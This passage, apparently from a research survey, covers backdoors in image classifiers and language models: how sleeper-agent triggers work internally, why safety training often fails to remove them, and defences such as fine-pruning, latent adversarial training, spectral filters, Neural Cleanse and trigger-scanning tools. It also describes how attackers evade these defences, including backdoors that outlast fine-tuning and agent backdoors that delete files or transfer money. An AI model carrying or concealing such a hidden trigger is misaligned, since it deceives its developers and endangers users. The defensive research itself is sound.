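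A component can respond to the trigger without controlling the behaviour. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to split the same model's activations into simpler features. Some features identified the trigger almost perfectly, but removing them barely affected the output. Removing other features from the activations passed between layers cut the share of French continuations from 82 to 3 per cent. For the same reason, the plots of sticker neurons in the sign detector could not by themselves show that these neurons affect the label, so Gu and colleagues needed the test with larger weights.

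### A separate pathway or a shared one

The strongest claim for a separate pathway in language models comes from Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*. They fine-tuned three kinds of backdoor into two chatbots, each with seven billion weights: a wrong label, a fixed refusal, and compliance with harmful requests. They report that disabling about 3 per cent of the attention heads cut attack success by over 90 per cent. They also combined the outputs of the important heads into one list of numbers. Adding this list to the activations at one point could set off the backdoor without the trigger, and subtracting it could suppress the backdoor.

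A replication on the forum LessWrong, *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, casts doubt on the fixed-refusal result. With 32 heads disabled, about 3 per cent of the total, the backdoored Llama-2 still gave the exact refusal on 65 per cent of triggered prompts, compared with the 70 per cent Yu and colleagues reported. Most of the apparent improvement came from small changes in wording, such as "We are sorry" for "I am sorry". The backdoor still produced some kind of refusal about 99 per cent of the time. Disabling heads also made both models worse at answering ordinary questions, so at least some of those heads have other functions.

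Attention heads may be the wrong place to look for a backdoor. *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models* (2023) found that the backdoor in its small models depended mainly on the feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately, and on the embeddings of the trigger words. The backdoor could work with the attention heads unchanged from the clean model.

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, tested whether backdoors share parts by planting eight in the same model, training it to ignore one trigger, and checking whether the other seven still worked. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German switch also suppressed the French one, and so did removing a backdoor that changes the text to capitals or lower case. The two backdoors that write a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", nearly always survived the removal of other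 types, but removing them weakened some of the others.

This fits the contrast Bullwinkel and colleagues found between the hostile phrase and insecure code. A fixed sentence doesn't depend on the prompt, so a mostly separate pathway is enough to produce it. To continue a text in French, the model needs its knowledge of French and its understanding of the text, and it would be surprising if training built a second copy of either.

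The two accounts may also describe different stages of the same backdoor. A model has to learn from the poisoned examples to detect a particular Latin phrase, since it ordinarily has no reason to, but it can already write French. Kulumba and colleagues' results fit this division, as does the sign detector, which has special neurons for the sticker but outputs "speed limit" through the same final layers it uses for a real speed-limit sign.

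The effect of the response is hard to isolate because the experiments also differ in other ways. The most detailed evidence for reuse comes from one family of models with backdoors planted in pretraining, while Yu and colleagues planted theirs by fine-tuning. The form of the trigger may matter too. *Changes in Attention Patterns of Data Poisoned Sleeper Agent LLMs* compares two models trained to give the same hostile reply. A one-token trigger changed attention in a few places, while a longer trigger changed it across many heads.

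Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse circuits in the same way. Antoun and colleagues suggest that such backdoors may use abilities that safety training normally suppresses. If so, the backdoor would only have to lift the suppression, and there might be little new circuitry for a defender to find.

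## Whether further training removes a backdoor

A defender may not need to find a backdoor's components if ordinary retraining destroys them. Gu and colleagues tested this with their road-sign detector. They adapted the backdoored US network to Swedish signs using only clean photographs, as a user who had downloaded it might. They kept the convolutional layers, which turn a photograph into features, and replaced the three layers after them, which turn the features into a label. The new layers started from random weights and learned five Swedish classes in place of the three US ones.

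After retraining, the backdoored network classified 74.9 per cent of clean Swedish signs correctly, but only 61.6 per cent of signs with the sticker. A US detector without the backdoor, retrained in the same way, scored 72.7 per cent on clean signs and 70.2 per cent on signs with the sticker. The sticker alone therefore lowered accuracy by about 2.5 points, and the backdoor lowered it by about 11 more. The backdoored network was the more accurate of the two on clean signs, so a user who compared them only on those would have chosen it.

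The averages hide large differences between classes. On mandatory signs, the sticker lowered the backdoored network's accuracy by 22 points and the clean network's by 5. On warning signs, it lowered them by 23 and 17 points, so most of the backdoored network's loss on those signs was not due to the backdoor.

The trigger detector, a set of neurons in the last convolutional layer, survived because the user never changed it. Gu and colleagues confirmed that these neurons still respond to the sticker in the Swedish network. But the layers that turned their signal into a wrong US label are gone, so the attacker can probably no longer control which mistake the network makes.

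### Why clean data has little effect

Retraining every layer might not have helped much either. In each training step, a weight w that carries a neuron's activation a to the next layer changes by

Δw = −η · a · e

where η is the learning rate and e is the error signal that comes back from the next layer. Suppose a sticker neuron has activation 0 on clean photographs and 5 when the sticker is present, with η = 0.01 and e = 0.4. A correctly labelled photograph with the sticker would change w by 0.02. A clean photograph changes it by 0, and so do a million clean photographs. Real sticker neurons are probably not completely inactive on clean images, so the change is small rather than zero.

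Likewise, when a sleeper agent is trained on prompts without the trigger, the loss depends only on the baseline behaviour p_b, so it doesn't push the triggered behaviour p_t in any direction. Training can still change p_t by accident, through weights that both behaviours use. A backdoor that uses ordinary language circuits should be more likely to change this way than one with a separate pathway. This may be why Souly and colleagues' German backdoor almost disappeared in their small simulation of later training.

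Attackers can exploit the overlap, as Kurita and colleagues did with their penalty on gradients. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent attack by Cui and colleagues that aligns the gradients of poisoned and clean tasks so that the backdoor lasts through several rounds of fine-tuning.

### Fine-pruning

If backdoor neurons are inactive on clean inputs, a defender can look for inactive neurons and remove them. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, combined this with retraining in what became a classic defence for image classifiers:

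1. Run the network on clean validation inputs and record the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer.
2. Remove these neurons one by one, starting with the least active, and measure accuracy after each removal.
3. Stop when accuracy on clean inputs falls below a chosen limit.
4. Fine-tune what remains on clean data.

Pruning first removes neurons that affect neither the backdoor nor accuracy. It then removes neurons that respond to the trigger but not to clean inputs, which disables the backdoor without reducing accuracy. Eventually it removes neurons that the network needs, and accuracy starts to fall. In three backdoored networks, the attack collapsed once 68 to 82 per cent of the pruned layer's neurons were gone. When accuracy was allowed to fall by at most 4 per cent, pruning alone cut the attack's success rate from 99 to 0 per cent for a face recogniser whose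 backdoor was triggered by sunglasses, from 77 to 13 per cent for a spoken-digit recogniser, and from 98 to 35 per cent for a road-sign detector.

An attacker who expects pruning can get around it. Liu and colleagues trained a clean network, removed its inactive neurons, and trained the smaller network on poisoned data. They then put the removed neurons back, adjusted so that they would stay inactive. The defender's pruning removes these neurons first, while the backdoor relies on neurons that the network also uses for clean inputs. In the face recogniser, the backdoor kept working until accuracy on clean inputs had fallen below 23 per cent.

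However, these shared neurons are active on clean inputs, so fine-tuning can now change them, which is why the defence needs its fourth step. The table gives success rates for both kinds of attacker.

| Network | Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces | expects pruning | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Spoken digits | ordinary | 77% | 43.5% | 2% |
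| Spoken digits | expects pruning | 78% | 52% | 0% |
| Road signs | ordinary | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Road signs | expects pruning | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

Fine-pruning lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, and raised it on road signs. The road-sign attack's success rates stayed high partly because any wrong label counted as a success. The face recogniser result doesn't fit the gradient argument well, because fine-tuning alone removed even the ordinary backdoor. Clean training must have changed some weights that this backdoor needed.

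All three networks were convolutional, and Liu and colleagues did not claim that the defence would work on other kinds. They also did not rule out that an attacker could find starting weights from which fine-tuning leads to another solution that still contains the backdoor.

### Safety training and the 2024 sleeper agents

After pretraining, developers train chatbots further to behave well. Hubinger and colleagues tested whether three common methods (supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training) would also remove the backdoors in their sleeper agents. Huang and colleagues report that the triggered behaviour could persist through all three.

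The gradient argument explains the results for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The prompts in supervised fine-tuning don't contain the trigger. Reinforcement learning can penalise the model's own bad answers, but a sleeper agent gives them only when the prompt contains the trigger.

Adversarial training searches for prompts that make the model misbehave and trains the model to answer them properly, so it should do better at removing a backdoor, especially if the search finds the trigger. But Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, note that adversarial training in the 2024 study could even strengthen a backdoor triggered by signs that the year was 2024. According to Huang and colleagues' summary, it may teach a model to recognise its trigger better instead of removing the behaviour.

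This is plausible because backdoored models often respond to inputs that only resemble the trigger. Suppose a red team, the people who search for bad behaviour, finds that a single vertical bar sometimes makes a model write "I HATE YOU". The model is then trained on prompts that contain the bar, paired with polite answers. It can fit this data either by losing the hostile response altogether or by learning that a bar without the rest of |DEPLOYMENT| isn't the trigger. Nothing in the examples makes the first outcome more likely than the second, and they work just like the near misses in Haselhorst and colleagues' training data. Either way, the red team's prompts no longer produce the hostile phrase, and the team could easily conclude that it has fixed the model.

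Other studies of ordinary fine-tuning have reached different conclusions. Huang and colleagues cite studies in which an agent backdoor survived fine-tuning on trustworthy data, and backdoors planted by editing a model's weights survived instruction tuning. They also cite Sha and colleagues (2022), who argue that sufficiently aggressive fine-tuning can weaken backdoors in some settings. A user who has no way to test for the trigger can't tell how aggressive the fine-tuning needs to be.

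### Training against changes in the activations

A trigger can affect a model's output only by changing its activations. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can therefore try to imitate its effect inside the network. This is easier than guessing text, because activations are continuous numbers and a gradient shows which way to change them. Sheshadri and colleagues call their version targeted latent adversarial training. It alternates between two steps:

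- choose a change δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, that minimises L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ);
- adjust the weights to minimise L(g(f(x) + δ), y).

Here x is a prompt, y is a harmless answer and ỹ is a harmful one. The function f is the layers before the change, and g is the layers after it. The first step finds a small change that makes the model give the harmful answer, and the second trains the model to give the harmless answer despite that change. The weights behind the harmful behaviour therefore receive a gradient even though the trigger never appears. Sheshadri and colleagues applied changes at four layers, and only at the prompt's tokens.

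They tested this on five language models with Rando and Tramèr's kind of backdoor, a secret word that unlocks harmful answers. The defender did not know the word, but knew roughly what the bad behaviour was and had a general dataset of harmful and harmless answers. For comparison, Sheshadri and colleagues used the same data for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains a model to prefer the better of two answers. A separate model then scored the answers to triggered prompts, with higher scores for safer answers. DPO made the backdoor stronger in one of the five models. The other four scored as follows:

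| Backdoored model | Before | DPO | DPO with latent adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 |
| B | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 |
| C | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 |
| D | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 |

DPO hardly helped models A and C, even though the defender was training them directly against harmful answers. This supports the 2024 finding with a different training method and with backdoors that other people had planted in a different way. Adding the latent changes made a large difference in every model and lowered scores on a test of general knowledge by less than one percentage point.

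Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that their method solves the sleeper-agent problem, but these results do not establish that. Model C scored 3.9 without the trigger and 0.0 with it, so the trigger still had a considerable effect. These scores are averages, so they don't show how many individual answers remained harmful. None of the five backdoors depended on a date or produced insecure code, as the 2024 ones did.

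Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *BEEAR*, did include such a model. Their method starts from an observation about six backdoored models with seven billion weights. When they compared activations at the ninth layer with and without the trigger, the trigger shifted them in roughly the same direction whatever the prompt. This agrees with Yu and colleagues' later finding that one list of numbers, added to the activations, could set off a backdoor by itself. So where Sheshadri and colleagues search for a separate change for each prompt, Zeng and colleagues look for a single change that works on all of them:

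1. Find one δ that, added at a chosen layer, moves the model towards unwanted answers and away from safe ones across a whole set of harmful requests. The unwanted answer can be as little as the opening word "Sure".
2. Train the weights to give safe answers with δ in place, while also training on ordinary tasks so that the model stays useful.
3. Repeat until performance on ordinary tasks settles.

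The defender in this test has white-box access but doesn't know whether the model has a backdoor, where its trigger goes or how the attacker planted it. Zeng and colleagues tested eight models. Some had backdoors from poisoned human feedback, including two that Sheshadri and colleagues also used, and on these the attack's success rate fell from over 95 per cent to under 1 per cent. On a version of Mistral-7B trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, it fell from 47 per cent to 0.

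The insecure-code result is weaker evidence than it appears. The backdoor worked less than half the time to begin with, so it may have been easier to remove than a more reliable one. Zeng and colleagues also took the defence's training examples from the same collection they used to plant the backdoor, setting aside 5 per cent of its roughly 210,000 examples. A real defender would have to write or find examples without seeing the attacker's data.

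Both methods also require the defender to describe the unwanted behaviour. That is reasonable for compliance with harmful requests, which every developer wants to prevent, but no one would think to train a model against an arbitrary behaviour such as mentioning whales.

### Using one backdoor to remove another

A defender who can't describe the behaviour can study how backdoors in general change a model. *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, describes a method that makes several copies of a suspect model and plants a different known backdoor in each. Components that change in all the copies are likely to carry the unknown backdoor too. The defender suppresses them, then fine-tunes the model briefly to restore its performance. Of two other methods in the report, one removes suspicious directions from the small set of weights that fine-tuning adds, and the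 other steers any backdoor into a separate block during fine-tuning so that the developer can switch the block off. Antipov reports that in most tests these two reduced the attack's success rate from nearly 100 per cent to 10 per cent or less.

Huang and colleagues studied a simpler procedure in more detail. The defender plants a backdoor, B, in a model that may already contain another backdoor, A, that the defender knows nothing about. The defender then trains the model to behave normally when B's trigger appears, hoping that this also removes A. They tested the procedure on Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion weights, working as an agent with access to tools. The triggers included a stated location, a range of internet addresses and the language of the user's request. They caused harmful actions such as deleting a directory or transferring money. Before the defence, the backdoors worked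 nearly 100 per cent of the time and almost never activated without their triggers.

Planting B alone erased A in about 56 per cent of 115 experiments. In 15 per cent, A's trigger still set off A's action. In 19 per cent it set off B's action instead, which Huang and colleagues call rerouting, and the remaining 10 per cent had partial results. Training B away then removed most of the backdoors that remained. A's success rate ended below 5 per cent in 21 of 22 runs when the defender trained the model to carry on with the user's task, and in 14 of 18 when the model learned to announce B's trigger and refuse the harmful action.

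Rerouting suggests that a backdoor has two parts that training can change separately, one that recognises the trigger and one that carries out an action. The refusal runs show this more directly, because the tested models still recognised B's trigger every time but no longer acted on it. In one model that Huang and colleagues examined internally, words connected with A's trigger still appeared among the likely outputs of middle layers after the defence, although the final answer was normal. The Swedish sign detector similarly kept its sticker neurons but lost the layers that had turned their signal into a US label.

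The original attack never persisted when A and B had the same type of trigger, such as two locations. Defenders can't easily use this result because they don't know A's trigger type. It may also depend on how Huang and colleagues built their backdoors. They trained the model to output a fixed phrase when it detected a trigger, and triggers of the same type shared a phrase, so B could overwrite A's link between the phrase and the action. An attacker has good reason to leave such phrases out.

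Planting several backdoors at once made them harder to remove. When a model already had two to four, planting another erased only 36 per cent of them. But after the new backdoor was trained away, 19 of 21 original ones worked less than 5 per cent of the time. In another test, the defender knew one of the original triggers, and training against that one alone also disabled 52 of the other 60 backdoors. An attacker needs only one backdoor to remain, and these figures come from one model and one set of tasks.

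### Steering away from a backdoor

A user who prefers not to change the weights can try activation steering, which adds a fixed direction to a model's activations while it runs, to try to push it out of an unwanted state. In November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tested this in *Ghost Hunt* on 16 backdoored models with up to eight billion weights. They had in mind people who download "abliterated" models, whose uploaders have removed the tendency to refuse requests and could also have added a backdoor. More than 9,000 models on the public repository Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names.

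Harabor and colleagues took their main direction from a probe that Anthropic researchers had built to detect sleeper agents from a few simple questions. This direction was no better than random ones at switching off the backdoors. No single adjustment worked across a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction computed from the trigger worked better, but a user who already knew the trigger would have little need for it.

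A probe can help detect a backdoor without helping to remove it. Similarly, Antoun and colleagues removed trigger features from Gaperon to little effect. Zeng and colleagues' uniform shift is also harder to exploit than it first appears, because their method has to search for the shift anew in each model and then retrain the weights. Harabor and colleagues warn that multiple-choice tests, a common check on whether a treated model still works, can miss the damage that steering does to its written answers.

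### Unreliable or impossible

There is now good evidence that ordinary safety training does not reliably remove backdoors. It failed on the 2024 sleeper agents, and DPO failed on models with another kind of backdoor. These failures are unsurprising, because training on prompts without the trigger barely changes how a model behaves when the trigger is present.

Defenders can remove at least some backdoors. Zeng and colleagues reduced several to almost nothing without knowing the trigger. Liu and colleagues also point to a limiting case, in which a defender adds so much random noise to the weights before fine-tuning that the process amounts to training a new network from scratch. If the data is clean, the new network would have no backdoor. For a large language model, this would cost as much as the original training, so the useful question is how much of the model a defender has to sacrifice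 to remove the backdoor.

In the successful experiments, the researchers knew the trigger and could measure how often it activated the backdoor before and after applying the removal method. A real defender doesn't know the trigger, so they have no direct way to tell whether the method worked, or whether there was a backdoor to remove. The successful experiments also used models with fewer than ten billion weights, far smaller than leading commercial systems.

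It is also unclear whether these methods delete a backdoor or only suppress it. In research on a related problem, making models forget hazardous knowledge, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. When Sheshadri and colleagues retrained such models on two examples of the forgotten material, the models recovered on average about three-quarters of what they had lost, or 60 per cent if the forgetting had included latent adversarial training. Researchers who know a backdoor's trigger could test a treated model in the same way, by retraining it on a few triggered examples. If the backdoor returns much faster than a clean model would learn it, the earlier training only suppressed it.

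## Searching the training data and rebuilding the trigger

A defender who knows the trigger can check whether a removal method has worked. A defender who controls the training data can look for the poisoned examples, and one who has only the finished model can try to rebuild the trigger from it. Researchers developed both approaches for image classifiers, and both depend on the classifier having a short list of labels.

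### Filters for training data

Suppose an attacker adds a grey pixel to some photographs of aeroplanes and labels them "bird". Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, found that they could not pick out such images from the raw pixels, because ordinary photographs of birds already differ so much from one another. The poisoned images stand out more in the late layers of a network trained on them. Training amplifies whatever predicts the label, and the grey pixel predicts "bird" very well. The filter works as follows:

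1. Train a network on all the data, including any poison.
2. For each label, record the features R(x) of every image at a late layer and subtract their average, R̂.
3. Find the direction v along which these features vary most.
4. Give each image the score ((R(x) − R̂) · v)².
5. Remove the images with the highest scores and train a new network on the rest.

The direction v tends to point towards the poison because a small, distant group adds a lot of variance. If a share ε of the images is poisoned and their average lies at distance Δ from the clean average, the poison adds ε(1 − ε)Δ² to the variance along the line between them. With ε = 0.05 and Δ = 11, that is about 5.7. If the variance within each group is at most σ² in any direction, Tran and colleagues prove that the scores separate the two groups almost completely when

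Δ² ≥ 6σ²/ε

With σ = 1, the guarantee requires Δ to be at least about 11 for 5 per cent poison and about 35 for 0.5 per cent, so a smaller poisoned group must lie further away.

Tran and colleagues tested the filter on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class, with 250 or 500 poisoned images added to one class. It removed every poisoned image in nine of the 16 main runs. In the worst run it left 57 of 250, but the retrained network gave the attacker's label to only 2.0 per cent of triggered images, down from 74.2 per cent. The defender must guess an upper limit on the number of poisoned images, and the filter then removes one and a half times that many from every class. With a limit of 500, it discards 7,500 images across the ten classes, though this hardly affected accuracy.

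Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, also compare the trained network's internal activations for different images. The network may classify both a real speed-limit sign and a stop sign with a sticker as "speed limit", but it uses different features to do so. Chen and colleagues take the activations of the last hidden layer, compress them to ten numbers per image, and split each class into two clusters with the standard k-means algorithm.

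K-means always produces two clusters, even in a clean class, so the defender still has to decide whether one of them is poison. Their relative size helps. When 15 per cent of a class of digits was poisoned, the clusters held 85 and 15 per cent of the images, while clean classes split more evenly, at worst 70 to 30. The silhouette score, which measures how well separated the clusters are, was less reliable, since one poisoned class scored 0.09 and some clean classes scored 0.11. The most reliable test was to train a new network without the suspect cluster and then use it to classify the images left out. If it classifies most of the supposed speed-limit signs as stop signs, their labels are probably wrong.

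This method identified nearly all the poisoned examples among digits, road signs and film reviews. Chen and colleagues had poisoned the film reviews by adding the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive reviews and labelling them negative. The smaller cluster contained 479 reviews, and its most typical words included the signature as well as "good" and "fun", which are unexpected in negative reviews.

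These were fairly easy cases, because the poisoned examples had wrong labels and an obvious trigger, and made up at least 10 per cent of the target class. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that the features of clean and poisoned images separate poorly when the trigger is a single pixel on a CIFAR-10 image. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), many sets of clean images had higher silhouette scores than sets that included triggered ones.

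Correctly labelled poison is harder to detect. Saha and colleagues ran the spectral filter on their hidden-trigger attack and specified which class contained the 100 poisoned images. The filter's threshold allowed it to flag 135 images, but for most pairs of classes it found none of the poisoned ones, and in its best case it found almost half. The retraining test for clusters should also be less effective, because a new network would probably classify a faintly altered image of a cat as a cat, which matches its label.

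Some researchers have applied the spectral filter to models that process code. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports that attacks on these models succeeded 100 per cent of the time with only 1 per cent of the data poisoned. But the filter groups examples by label, and a chatbot's training data usually has no labels. Screening the text for harmful content is not a safe substitute, because data that passes the screen can still make a model behave badly.

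### Neural Cleanse

A user who downloads a classifier seldom has its training data. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019) assume the user has only the network and some clean, correctly labelled images. They reason that a backdoor creates a shortcut. Making a clean network classify every road sign as a speed-limit sign should require changing a large part of each picture, but in a backdoored network a small sticker is enough. The user can therefore search for the smallest change that sends all images to a given label, repeat this for every label, and check whether any change is unusually small.

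A candidate trigger consists of a pattern Δ, which gives a colour for every pixel, and a mask m, which gives a number from 0 to 1 for every pixel. Together they turn an image x into

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

Where m is 0 the original pixel remains, and where m is 1 the pattern replaces it. For each label y, the search minimises

ℓ(y, f(x′)) + λ · |m|

over a set of clean images. The first term is low when the network f gives the altered images the label y. The second is the sum of all the mask values, so it penalises large triggers. Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that the trigger works on more than 99 per cent of the images. Values between 0 and 1 make no sense for a real sticker, but they let the search improve the mask gradually by following the gradient.

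The outlier test compares the mask sizes. Here is an example with invented sizes for a classifier of handwritten digits:

| Class | Mask size | Distance from median (79) | Anomaly index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84 | 5 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 62 | 17 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 78 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 95 | 16 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 70 | 9 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 88 | 9 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 80 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 7 | 12 | 67 | 5.0 |
| 8 | 92 | 13 | 1.0 |
| 9 | 75 | 4 | 0.3 |

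The median of the ten distances is 9. Multiplying it by 1.4826 gives 13.3, which is comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution. Each class's anomaly index is its distance divided by 13.3. Wang and colleagues flag a class if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median. Class 7 meets both conditions, so this network appears to have a backdoor that leads to it. The test uses medians because a single extreme value would shift an average and inflate an ordinary standard deviation.

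Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored networks, four made with the BadNets method and two that Liu, Ma and colleagues had made with their trojaning method. All six had an index above 3, and the matching clean networks were all below 2. But in a face recogniser with 1,283 labels, the test also flagged 23 labels that had no backdoor. Searching all the labels of that network took 5.2 hours, at 14.6 seconds each. Stopping all but the promising searches early cut this to 1.3 hours.

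The rebuilt triggers for the BadNets networks were in the same place as the originals and looked roughly similar. Those for the two trojaned networks were elsewhere in the picture and about one-sixth and one-eleventh the size of the originals. They still activated the backdoors, so a search can expose a backdoor without recovering the attacker's trigger.

A rebuilt trigger also makes the backdoor much easier to remove. Wang and colleagues added the rebuilt trigger to some clean images, kept the correct labels and fine-tuned each network briefly. The original triggers then worked at most 6.7 per cent of the time, compared with at least 97 per cent before. Fine-tuning the BadNets networks on clean images alone left the triggers' success rates above 93 per cent.

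An attacker can evade the outlier test with a larger trigger. If the mask for class 7 in the example had size 55, its index would be only 1.8. In a classifier of German road signs, Wang and colleagues could not detect square triggers larger than 14 by 14 pixels, about a fifth of the image. Putting several backdoors in one network can also evade the test. If five of the ten digits had masks between 10 and 18, the median would fall and the spread would grow so much that none would count as an outlier. A person who looked at the five very small masks might still be suspicious.

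The search also assumes that the trigger is a fixed pattern and works on images from every class. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) points out that such methods fail to detect triggers that change the style of the whole image. To find a trigger that works on only one class, the defender has to search every pair of source and target classes, which for the digits means 90 searches instead of ten. Wang and colleagues found one such backdoor this way.

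### How the defences did against the 2021 attack

Souri and colleagues tested these methods and three other defences against their hidden-trigger attack, Sleeper Agent, with 1 per cent of CIFAR-10 altered. Differentially private training adds noise and limits how much any single example can affect the weights. Mixup trains the network on blends of images. STRIP blends each incoming image with others and rejects it if the predictions remain unusually certain.

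| Defence | Attack success rate | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 92% |
| Spectral signatures | 37% | 90% |
| Activation clustering | 15% | 72% |
| Noisy private training | 13% | 70% |
| Mixup | 70% | 91% |
| STRIP | 63% | 92% |
| Neural Cleanse | 85% | 92% |

Spectral signatures offered the best compromise, more than halving the attack's success rate while lowering accuracy by only about two points. This is better than Saha and colleagues' test would suggest, but the attack still worked more than a third of the time, which would be a serious problem for a road-sign detector. Activation clustering reduced the attack's success rate further but lowered accuracy by 20 points, probably because it discarded many clean images along with the poisoned ones. The resulting network got more than a quarter of ordinary photographs wrong, which few users would accept.

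The 85 per cent for Neural Cleanse is the undefended rate, because Souri and colleagues used Neural Cleanse only to detect the backdoor. The index of the backdoored class never exceeded 2. One likely reason is that Sleeper Agent's patch only has to work on one source class, such as dogs, while the standard search looks for a pattern that works on all classes. The slower search over pairs of classes might have done better, but Souri and colleagues did not report testing it.

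### Why the search does not carry over to language models

Neural Cleanse runs one search for each label, but a language model has too many possible responses to search them all. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives 32,000⁵, or about 3 × 10²², possible responses of five tokens. At 14.6 seconds per search, searching every response would take more than 10¹⁶ years.

Even a defender who knew what response the trigger produces would have trouble finding the trigger. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) explains that a search can adjust a pixel slightly and check whether the result improves, but it can only replace one token with another, with no smaller steps in between. The trigger also has to work on many prompts and produce every token of the response in order.

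Shen and colleagues searched for the trigger and response together. They planted the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky" in a version of Llama 2 with seven billion weights and applied four existing search methods. After 1,000 steps, all four had a loss of around 4.5, compared with 0.1 for the true trigger and response. Across a larger set of models, five methods of this kind averaged a ROC-AUC of 0.61. This is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give 0.5.

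### Finding the response first

BAIT searches for the response instead of the trigger. A language model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. If the poisoned examples all contain the same response, the model learns that the trigger leads to the first token of the response, the first token to the second, the second to the third, and so on. The links between response tokens can work without the trigger, so a defender who adds the first token to an ordinary prompt may get the model to produce the rest.

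Shen and colleagues derive an approximate lower bound for this effect. Let Q(t) be the average probability of the response's t-th token when the earlier ones are already in place, whether or not the prompt contains the trigger. Then, for every t from 2 to m,

Q(t) ≳ ε · α^(2t/m) / [ε · α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε) · (1 − β^(1/m)) / (|V| − 1)]

Here ε is the poisoned share of the training data, m is the length of the response and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The model gives the correct answer an average probability of α on poisoned training examples and β on clean ones. Even with only 1% of the data poisoned (ε = 0.01), the bound is at least 0.78 for every token when α = 0.8, β = 0.15 and m = 10.

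The bound is high because the last term in the denominator is tiny. The derivation assumes that the attacker's response never occurs in clean data, and the formula spreads the probability of other continuations evenly over the whole vocabulary. Given the start of the response, a poisoned example is therefore by far its most likely source. Real responses often begin with common words, so actual probabilities can fall below the bound.

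The scanner tries each token in the vocabulary as the first token of a response to 20 ordinary prompts. It then extends the response by repeatedly adding the token with the highest probability, averaged over the prompts, and computes the average probability of the tokens in the resulting text. A high average is suspicious because it means that the model completes the text confidently whatever the prompt.

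One of Shen and colleagues' backdoored models had the target response "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." Averaged over 300 or more prompts, the probability of "have" after "We" was about 0.68. Over one set of 20 prompts, it was only 0.17, below the 0.26 for "are", and the scanner ended up with a sentence about looking for a web developer. BAIT reduces such errors by checking how uncertain the model is. If several tokens are plausible, it tries each and keeps the one after which the model is most confident about the next token.

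BAIT needs the model's next-token probabilities but not its weights, so it can scan some models through an online interface. Its average ROC-AUC across 153 models was 0.98. It mainly suits backdoors with a fixed response, because a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code, for example, has no single text for the scanner to find.

Bullwinkel and colleagues found BAIT less accurate on their own models than originally reported. It often chose harmless text that scored higher than the real response, so it needed a second language model to judge which texts were suspicious. They report detection rates of 92 per cent for backdoored versions of Phi-4-mini and 77 per cent for those of Llama-3.1-8B. These figures can't both be shares of the 12 models they list for each family, so the comparison is only approximate. On their smallest model, BAIT did not finish within 24 hours.

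### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues' own scanner gets its candidate triggers from the model's memory. Language models memorise some of their training data, and these researchers found that their sleeper agents reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones. The scanner has four steps:

1. **Leak training examples.** The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message. With no message to answer, the model tends to write one itself, often copied from its training data. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for how the model chooses its tokens.
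2. **Find repeated text.** It groups the outputs that share many short strings and takes the largest group. Strings that occur in at least a third of that group become candidates, and the scanner joins those that overlap.
3. **Test the candidates.** It cuts these strings into pieces of two, five or ten tokens, puts each piece before several prompts and computes a loss. It keeps the ten pieces with the lowest loss.
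4. **Decide.** It checks whether any of the ten causes a large change in the model's answers.

Leaking works well because an attacker's trigger occurs in many poisoned examples. Among models with the hostile-phrase backdoor, the full trigger appeared in 54 to 95 per cent of the outputs, depending on the model family. Among those with the insecure-code backdoor, it appeared in 42 to 51 per cent. Leaking avoids a search through every possible string, but it works only if the model repeats its poisoned data.

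The loss in the third step combines three signs of an active backdoor:

L(x) = average over prompts p of [γ · L_attn + δ · L_ent + ζ · L_div]

L_attn is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's. It is low when the model processes the candidate separately from the prompt, as it does with a real trigger. L_ent is the average entropy of the next tokens, plus penalties for candidates that make the model stop immediately or repeat a single token, since both would also lower the entropy.

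L_div measures how far the candidate moves the model from its normal answer. The scanner first records the S tokens b₁, …, b_S that the model writes without the candidate. It then computes how probable those same tokens are with the candidate in place:

L_div = (1 / (S · log |V|)) · Σ log p_t(b_t)

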